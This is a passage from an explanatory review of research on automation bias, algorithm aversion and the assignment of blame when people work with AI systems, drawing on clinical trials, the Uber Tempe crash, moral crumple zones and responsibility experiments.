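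Jovchevski and colleagues give a better example. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income can probably repay, but an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer follows the rating because the system has usually been accurate, even though he knows its training data contained too few people with irregular incomes. He is at fault even if he is unsure of his own judgment, since he knows a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

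An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues shows that people can give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an AI. Participants studied another player's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, only 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when they received advice to cooperate that they believed came from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The participants had seen the contrary evidence and formed their own view of it, so inattention alone does not explain the result. The result fits Postman's claim that people grant machines a special authority, although participants may have assumed that an AI predicts behaviour better than an expert.

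The two failures also differ morally. Jovchevski and colleagues compare failing to check with negligence, since the person did not take the care her job demanded. Someone who checks and then defers has taken that care but given up her own judgment. They add that neither description applies when the contrary evidence was out of practical reach. An officer with forty claims to finish, who needs ten minutes to open each wage record, is overworked rather than biased.

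### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the largest measured effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

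| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a medical product, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

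Unlike these suggestions, language models can give fluent reasons and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians' accuracy on clinical questions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent when they used a language model. But physicians who had the right answer sometimes gave it up when the model offered a wrong one. They resisted the wrong advice 92 percent of the time if the model cited nothing that supported its answer, but only 35 percent of the time if it cited a source that seemed to support it.

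Supporting citations also raised physicians' acceptance of correct advice from 34 to 77 percent. Physicians seem to have relied on the citation instead of checking the answer, which helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole difference.

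*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a leading language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. The review adds that junior staff and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often, and that written or visual explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that fluent language makes automation bias worse than a bare score does, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

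Trials closer to ordinary clinical work have found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI system. The system gave a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were less accurate after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6 percent), and only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

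The pathologists' results differ from the radiologists' partly because the studies counted different things. The pathologists' 12 harmful adoptions were 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of the 120 in which the system was wrong. A hospital needs the first figure to know how many patients a system will harm, but the second is a better measure of how well its staff resist bad advice. Even the 10 percent figure is much lower than the radiologists' results would suggest.

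*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier, a program trained to sort notes into groups, could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The two groups also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong. If its assessments mostly matched their own, these comparisons would not have revealed whether they were following it.

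Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has grown. They add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Researchers have few long-term studies and little access to data on everyday use. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of AI-assisted work. If that finding holds up, people who rely on a system may gradually become worse at catching its errors.

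### People who do not defer

Doctors often perform worse than a good AI system they have access to, whereas a general tendency to defer should bring them close to its performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial, AI assistance improved diagnosis, but physicians who worked with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. The physicians did not simply copy the model's answers. They may have rejected good advice or not known how to get it from the model.

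Psychologists call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may avoid it afterwards, even when it performs better than they do. Both tendencies can occur in the same office, where some officers accept every flag and others distrust the software after one embarrassing case.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public administration. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, which the researchers called selective adherence. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

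The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but found no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to bias. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens and may not apply to officials.

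Selective adherence would be hard to detect in a single case. Suppose an officer accepts a red flag at once when the claimant has a foreign name but opens the wage record when the name is familiar. Each time she follows the score, she appears to trust the software, but her prejudice determines when she checks it. Making the software less persuasive would not fix this. The department would have to compare the flags she checks with those she accepts without checking.

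Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are a more encouraging example. They used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family and evidently used it. They were not a random sample of officials, but they were doing their real jobs, which makes the result more convincing than laboratory findings.

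Experience with AI may explain some of the variation. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew more. If the same holds in a benefits office, a short introduction to the software could make officers trust it more than they would with no training.

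Across these results, people defer more to a machine when checking is laborious and its advice looks well supported, and less when they have useful information of their own. This is evidence against a bias that affects everyone who works with a machine.

### Off-loading the watching or the responsibility

One finding in Skitka's study fits less well with the idea that conscience plays little part. After their flights, the students rated statements such as "The AMA allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events" (the AMA was the aid). Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors of both kinds. This looks like displacement of responsibility, but "responsibility for gauge events" can also mean the job of watching the gauges. A student could hand over that job and still think a missed event was his own fault. The students also gave their ratings after making the errors, so their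 answers could be explanations they arrived at later.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This suggests that attention partly depends on what people think they will have to answer for. An officer may be careless because she already regards the decision as the software's.

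People can also appear to trust a tool when they are using it to protect themselves from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

### When always following makes fewer errors

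People often treat deference as a fault because they imagine that a careful reviewer would do better than the system. She would do better only if she corrected more errors than she added. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs corrects 200 errors and adds 475.

| | Follow every output | Use the reviewer |
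|---|---|---|
| System errors that remain | 500 | 300 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 0 | 475 |
| Total errors | 500 | 775 |

The reviewer corrects 200 errors and adds 475, so the office would make fewer mistakes if she always followed the system. She would reduce errors only if she wrongly overrode fewer than 200 of the system's 9,500 correct decisions, or about 2.1 percent.

More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

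*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

The limit becomes stricter as the system improves. If the system were wrong in only 100 of the 10,000 cases, the same reviewer would have to override less than about 0.4 percent of its correct outputs, and few people are that careful. Skitka's students showed the same trade-off on a small scale. With the aid, they made about six more errors on the events where it failed but about eleven fewer on the rest.

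An officer is not at fault merely for following a good system. Some of the people whom researchers describe as biased may have adopted the policy that produces the fewest mistakes, even if they did so because they were tired. To show that their deference is a fault, a critic has to show that they could have told the wrong outputs from the right ones well enough to make fewer mistakes than they would by always deferring.

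The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If stopping an honest claimant's money does more harm than paying a dishonest one, the reviewer may be worth having even though she increases the total number of errors. In the example, she adds 475 errors and corrects 200, so she does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than about 2.4 times as serious as those she adds.

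The result also depends on which cases the officer reviews. In the first section's invented fraud figures, 495 of the 585 flagged claims were honest. An officer who reviewed only the flagged claims and caught 40 percent of the mistakes would clear 198 honest claimants. Even if she also wrongly cleared all 90 fraudulent claims, she would reduce the number of errors. A department that quotes only the software's overall accuracy may therefore persuade its officers to defer to the software on flagged claims, where they should not.

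The bigger problem with always following the system is that nobody checks it. Suppose employers switch to a new payroll format and the system's errors rise from 500 to 1,500. The reviewer, with the same abilities as before, would miss 900 errors and introduce 425 new ones, for a total of 1,325. Her review is now worthwhile, because it reduces errors once the system's error rate exceeds about 11 percent. But an office that stopped checking when the system was accurate would not know that it had become worse.

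The office can guard against this without asking her to question every output. It could have someone check a random sample of 200 cases a month, with enough time to get each one right. At the old error rate, the sample would contain about ten mistakes, and at the new one about thirty. The officer could then follow the system in routine cases and look closely at those with a warning sign, such as the same wages entered twice.

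## The view that blame falls on the nearest human

On the fourth account, people blame the human closest to the harm, whether that person felt like an instrument, wanted protection from blame or trusted the score too much. An officer who follows an accurate system may make fewer mistakes than one who second-guesses it, but that may not help her when a mistake is discovered.

There is good reason to expect blame to fall on the officer. Unlike the software, she can explain, apologise or face a penalty, and a claimant who has lost his flat wants someone to do so. Her name is on the file, and her click was the last human act before the payment stopped. The engineers who wrote the software may have done more to cause the error, but the claimant has never met them and probably cannot find out who they are. Saying "the algorithm flagged it" can also count against her, because people may ask why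 she didn't check.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

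One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the amount of water from a tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

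Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish replies that the plant's managers were human too. They had saved money by having workers cut corners on valve tests and had kept the reactor running for weeks despite knowing about the blockages.

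Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, he needed to lower the nose. But the angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

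The French investigators listed the system's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish also blames the rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

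A company can create a similar position for its customers. In 2015 Tesla proposed requiring drivers to approve each automated lane change with the turn signal. The benefits officer's click can work the same way. If she has no time to check the claim, her click adds no judgment but still makes the decision count as hers.

Calling someone a moral crumple zone means claiming that they received most of the blame and that they had too little control to deserve it. Elish supports the first claim with selected headlines, which show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. The second claim is debatable even in Elish's own cases. She writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so they probably deserved some of the blame.

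Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. A New York Times headline attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake". The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was that patients said they felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that people are most likely to blame the operator soon after a well-publicised accident. Her cases also suggest that people blame the operator more when the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent the harm.

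### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

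| Seconds before impact | The software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
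| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

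Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager. According to Uber, its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

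Vasquez's own part in the crash was serious. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to avoid the collision.

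These findings make Vasquez a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than she first seemed. Elish relied on early reports, written when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the screen she used to monitor the car. But the NTSB also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for not guarding against it. Vasquez had ridden the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had given a monotonous job to one person and hardly checked whether she was doing it.

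The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal blame. The decisions about criminal charges were more one-sided. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. A year later, Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county who reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter and sent the case back to the local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation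 (Shepardson, 2023).

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test self-driving cars in the state. But Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. She could have prevented the death, so her conviction doesn't prove that they blamed the wrong person. It fits Elish's argument because Uber had chosen to make one poorly supervised person its main safeguard, and the criminal case dealt only with that person's failure. When Vasquez pleaded guilty, The Independent still described the car as "fully autonomous".

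### An AI partner compared with a human partner

Accidents show where people placed blame in particular cases, but not whether they placed it there because a machine was involved. To find that out, researchers have to compare responses to the same mistake with and without a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications. One member was always a human, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. The story didn't indicate which of them had caused the mistake. Participants then used sliders to assign responsibility from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the first human. Some versions described that human as an employee, and others asked participants to imagine themselves in the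 role.

| Study and mistake | Whom participants judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (302 people): discrimination | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Study 2 (602 people): falsified financial information | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Study 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Study 3 (296 people): loans that applicants could not repay | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
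| Study 4 (601 people): discrimination | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Study 4: discrimination | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human who worked with an AI. (For falsified information, the paper also gives a score of 65.6, which would make the difference 14.2 points, but its other statistics fit 64.6.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. The effect was smallest in the first study, which used a single slider, while the others used the average of three.

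Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people see the AI as lacking autonomy. It works within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the second study, participants also rated the relative autonomy of the two team members. These ratings statistically accounted for about 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average rise in responsibility, or roughly 44 percent. The researchers tested two other explanations and found no support for either. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth. They did think the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they assigned responsibility.

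The evidence for the role of autonomy is only suggestive. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have decided that the human was responsible and then rated him as freer to fit that judgment. A stronger test would vary how much freedom the AI has and see whether judgments of responsibility change with it.

The studies are also limited because all four used imagined mistakes at a bank and none was preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants also had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility in an imaginary job, yet they were still easier on themselves than on others. In the fourth study, they gave themselves 55.6 points when they worked with an AI but gave another employee in the same position 64.1.

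The results suggest that a person receives more of the blame when sharing it with an AI than with a colleague. A person with an AI partner may still receive less blame than someone with no partner, but none of the studies tested this by including a human who had made the mistake alone. The sliders divided a fixed amount of responsibility between two team members, and in the last three studies the AI received between 35 and 44 points out of 100.

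### When a machine softens the blame

Other experiments have found that delegating to a machine does give people some protection from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared people who delegated a decision to a machine with people who delegated it to another person. When the result harmed someone, those who had used a machine avoided punishment more easily. This laboratory experiment suggests that decision-makers may have an extra reason to delegate sensitive decisions to machines.

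This differs from Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, in which delegating to a computerised die spared people less punishment than delegating to another player, perhaps because a die cannot do a job well or badly. Leaving a harmful decision to chance may seem reckless, while giving a task to a machine may seem like a reasonable choice that turned out badly. But the experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

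Bigman and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, studied how people react to companies that discriminate against women or men in hiring. Across eight studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attributed this to participants being less inclined to think that an algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

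That reasoning makes sense as a judgment of character, but it is a poor guide to responsibility. A company that rejects qualified women because of bad software may not dislike women, yet it chose the software and could have tested it. The rejected applicants are as badly off either way. If people are less angry at the company, it may have less reason to fix the problem.

### Why the results differ

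The findings are easier to reconcile if people assigning blame consider whether a human could have stepped in. Nyilasy and colleagues described a human who worked alongside the AI and could presumably have noticed the mistake. In Bigman and colleagues' comparison, an algorithm had replaced the human decision-maker. The accidents fit the same pattern. The Therac-25 technicians could not tell that the machine was failing and largely escaped blame, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or if strict procedures constrained the human, but they did not test this.

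The studies also differ in whether people were judging an employee or an organisation. Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants no sliders for the bank or the software vendor, so they could only divide responsibility within the team. Bigman and colleagues asked about the company. An AI could therefore make people more lenient towards a bank and also lead them to assign a larger share of the team's responsibility to its loan officer.

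A person's share of the blame can rise while the amount of blame she receives falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that people direct 100 units of blame at a team of two employees, and the first employee receives 51. An AI then replaces the second employee. If the first employee's share rises to 65 percent but the total falls to 75 units because people are less outraged, she receives about 49 units, slightly less than before. If the total stays at 100, she receives 65. Nyilasy and colleagues measured only how people divided the responsibility, so their results fit both outcomes.

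The stakes may also matter. Participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment could punish the decision-maker, whereas moving a slider about an imaginary bank had no consequences for anyone. Someone who assigns herself 56 points out of 100 in a survey might accept much less if her job depended on her answer. People may also want to be surer of what someone did before punishing them than before giving an opinion. No experiment described here varied only the stakes, so it is unclear how much of the difference the stakes explain.

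The experiments also differed in the position of the person being judged. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, decision-makers chose to hand a decision over, like the manager who buys fraud software for the benefits office. In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiment, employees worked alongside a system, as the officer does. In the same case, the software could therefore protect the manager from blame while exposing the officer to it.

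### Does blaming the machine work?

Shifting blame to an automated system seems to work better for organisations and managers than for the employee who had the last chance to prevent the harm. A department whose software wrongly stops payments can expect less outrage than one whose officials stop them out of prejudice. But if an officer could have reversed the software's decision, people are likely to ask why she didn't. She is most exposed to blame if she was visibly careless, as Vasquez was, because her mistake is then much easier to understand than the software's.

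The experiments may still overstate how well the excuse works. Participants learned about the machine from the researchers, who had no reason to mislead them. A claimant hears about it from an official who has something to gain, and he may discount what she says or resent her for saying it. The excuse could therefore fail even where people would be more lenient if someone neutral told them about the machine's involvement.

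If Nyilasy and colleagues are right that people blame the officer because they think she was free to decide, saying "the algorithm flagged it" does not answer the main accusation. She would have a better defence if she could show that she had forty claims to process that day, that her screen hid the wage records, or that she needed a supervisor's signature to continue a flagged payment. These facts would also draw attention to the manager who set her workload and decided how much she could see.

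## Do people feel less responsible when a machine takes part?

Observers may blame the officer no matter what she says about the software. How responsible she feels is a separate question, and the accounts differ on it.

| Account | How responsible the person feels | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The agentic shift | Less responsible whenever a machine seems to have decided, even in private and after a good result | Follows the machine into harm that he would avoid if he acted alone |
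| The machine as cover | As responsible as before, or less only when it suits him | Turns to the machine when he has something to gain or blame to avoid |
| Misplaced trust and attention | About as responsible as for any other mistake | Follows wrong advice and misses problems even when nothing is at stake |

The fourth account is about observers, so it doesn't directly predict how responsible people feel. But people may judge themselves as they judge others. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies assigned themselves more responsibility for an imagined mistake when their partner was an AI rather than a human.

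The same conduct can fit all three accounts, so ratings of responsibility are better evidence. But a low rating may be accurate, because someone who could not have prevented a harm should feel less responsible for it. Researchers therefore need to know how much control people had before they can conclude that a machine distorted their judgment.

### Orders from a robot

Psychologists in Poland repeated Milgram's experiment with a humanoid robot instructing 20 people and a professor instructing another 20 (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*). They used a shortened procedure that stops at the tenth button, 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and both who defied the robot stopped at the eighth.

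Groups of 20 are too small for the identical totals to show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 percentage points in the professor's favour to 21 in the robot's. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, would have given a significant difference only if obedience to the robot had fallen to 11 of 20 or lower. The experiment rules out the idea that people simply dismiss a robot that tells them to hurt someone, but it doesn't rule out a moderate drop in obedience.

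Stopping early also makes a difference harder to find. In the versions of Milgram's experiment with audible protests, the learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts, so a procedure that ends there leaves out the part where people had the most reason to refuse.

A second experiment, reported by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, gave people a dull task instead of a cruel one. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants had to change the extensions of computer files, and a humanoid robot or a human urged them on whenever they paused for more than ten seconds. The researchers found that 63 percent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the human. People supervised by the robot changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for those supervised by the human.

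The robot seems to have been the weaker supervisor, but the 12-point gap in obedience is not firmly established. A study would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of that size, far more than experiments of this kind usually have. Earlier research found similar or lower rates of obedience to robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss* describes an experiment in which 46 percent of participants kept renaming files for 80 minutes under a small, childlike robot, even after indicating that they wanted to quit.

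Neither Polish paper's abstract reports how responsible participants felt, and the obedience figures don't measure it. The robot stood in a university laboratory, so participants could reasonably assume that psychologists had programmed it and would step in if someone was in danger. They may have been obeying the university, much as a defender of Postman would say an officer obeys her department. They may also have trusted the robot's judgment. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating a burning building, in which most people followed a robot's suggestion to escape through a dark room with no visible exit, though none of them were trying to avoid guilt or blame.

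In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young compared an autonomous robot with one that a person controlled remotely, and also tried robots with different bodies. About half of the participants continued with a tedious task after saying they wanted to stop, and the researchers found no effect of either the robot's body or its perceived autonomy. They suggest that its perceived authority matters more. If people obeyed because they thought the robot itself had decided, they should have obeyed the remote-controlled robot less. The result fits better with obedience to whoever put the robot in charge, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

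### A selfish choice shared with a computer

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used an economic experiment to measure directly how responsible people felt. They recruited 399 people in Jena, Germany, most of them students, and had some choose between two ways of dividing money. The fair option gave everyone 10 euros, while the selfish one gave the chooser 12 and left a recipient with 2.

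The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, one person chose alone. In the second, two people chose, and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it. The third was the same except that a computer chose in place of the second person, who still received the money. The computer picked the selfish option as often as people had in an earlier session. Participants knew this, so they had the same grounds for predicting a computer's choice as a person's.

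After choosing, but before learning the result, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible they would feel if the selfish division took effect.

| Comparison | Difference in felt responsibility for the outcome | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing alone, compared with a human partner | 14.1 points higher | 7.6 to 20.5 higher |
| Choosing with a computer, compared with a human partner | 2.4 points lower | 8.9 lower to 4.2 higher |

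People felt less responsible when they shared the choice, and sharing it with a computer reduced their sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person. They felt about 16 points less responsible with a computer than when they chose alone. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel more responsible with a computer than with a human partner, because a computer has no free will and cannot weigh consequences as people do. Participants evidently did not reason this way about their own responsibility.

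This is the most direct support for the claim that people feel less responsible when a machine takes part. It is poor support for Postman's claim that computers have a special power to take responsibility away, since people also felt less responsible when their partner was a second student. The reduction may also have been partly justified, because a selfish choice guarantees the selfish division only when a person chooses alone. Yet a person with a partner could still prevent that division by choosing the fair one, and so had as much power to protect the recipient as a person choosing alone.

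Participants rated their partner's responsibility on a separate slider, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100. On average, they gave a computer partner about 15 points less than a human one, but felt no more responsible themselves. Sharing a decision with a machine apparently left some of the responsibility with nobody, which is closer to diffusion than to Postman's transfer.

People who chose the selfish option may be an exception. The gap between the ratings of computers and human partners came mainly from participants who had chosen the fair option. Those who had chosen selfishly were apparently more willing to rate the computer like a fellow decision-maker. The cover view would predict this, because they had something to excuse. Or people who already thought a computer could share the responsibility may have found it easier to choose selfishly.

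Other measures differed little between the three arrangements, and the differences in guilt were not significant. People who chose alone felt 5.5 points more responsible for the recipient's payment than those with a human partner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People chose selfishly least often when alone, more often with a computer and most often with a human partner, but these differences were not significant either. In the 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, which involved only human partners, 65 percent chose selfishly when two people had to agree and 26 percent when they chose alone. That experiment had far fewer participants, so its large effect may have been partly due to chance.

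The Jena study calls for caution because its reported result changed between versions. In a conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" when comparing machine partners with human ones. The 2018 paper and the journal article, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), report no such effect. The results may differ because the answer depends on which kind of responsibility is considered. In the 2018 paper, people felt 18.7 points more responsible for the other player's payment when a computer had taken over that player's choice, which makes sense because the other player could no longer look after himself.

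### When the machine leaves only one option

Some systems leave a person almost no part in the decision, compared with half in a shared choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. The participant then saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

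An AI system greyed out actions it had classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one for the participant to choose from. These always included a safe action in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Only the group with a single action felt less responsible. The researchers found no significant differences between people with two, four and six actions. People with two actions could easily have said that the AI had done much of the deciding, since it had already ruled out four of the six possibilities. They still felt about as responsible as people with a free choice. This counts against Postman if he meant that people disown a decision whenever a computer seems to have made it. It also fits poorly with a simple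 version of the cover view, since these participants had a ready excuse and did not use it, although they had little to gain from doing so.

The paper gives conflicting answers about whether the lost responsibility passed to the AI. If Postman's account is right, the AI's rating should rise as the person's falls. The abstract states that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between the groups. The results section, however, reports a significant overall effect on those ratings (p < 0.01) and a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups (p < 0.02). It describes the ratings as having "varied more" with one action, without making clear whether they were higher or lower. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ significantly between the groups.

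### Excuse or accurate judgment?

People with one action had good reason to rate themselves as less responsible. They could only take the action the AI had left them or do nothing, and in the last round neither would have prevented the crash. They also agreed less that they had caused the crash and could have prevented it, which concerns the control condition for moral responsibility, and that they could have foreseen it and understood why it happened, which concerns the knowledge condition. If they lacked both control and knowledge, these lower ratings were accurate.

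In the last round, all six actions led to a crash, so nobody in any group could have prevented it. People who had picked from six plausible actions did not know this and probably thought that another would have worked. If so, having more options made them feel responsible for a crash they could not have avoided.

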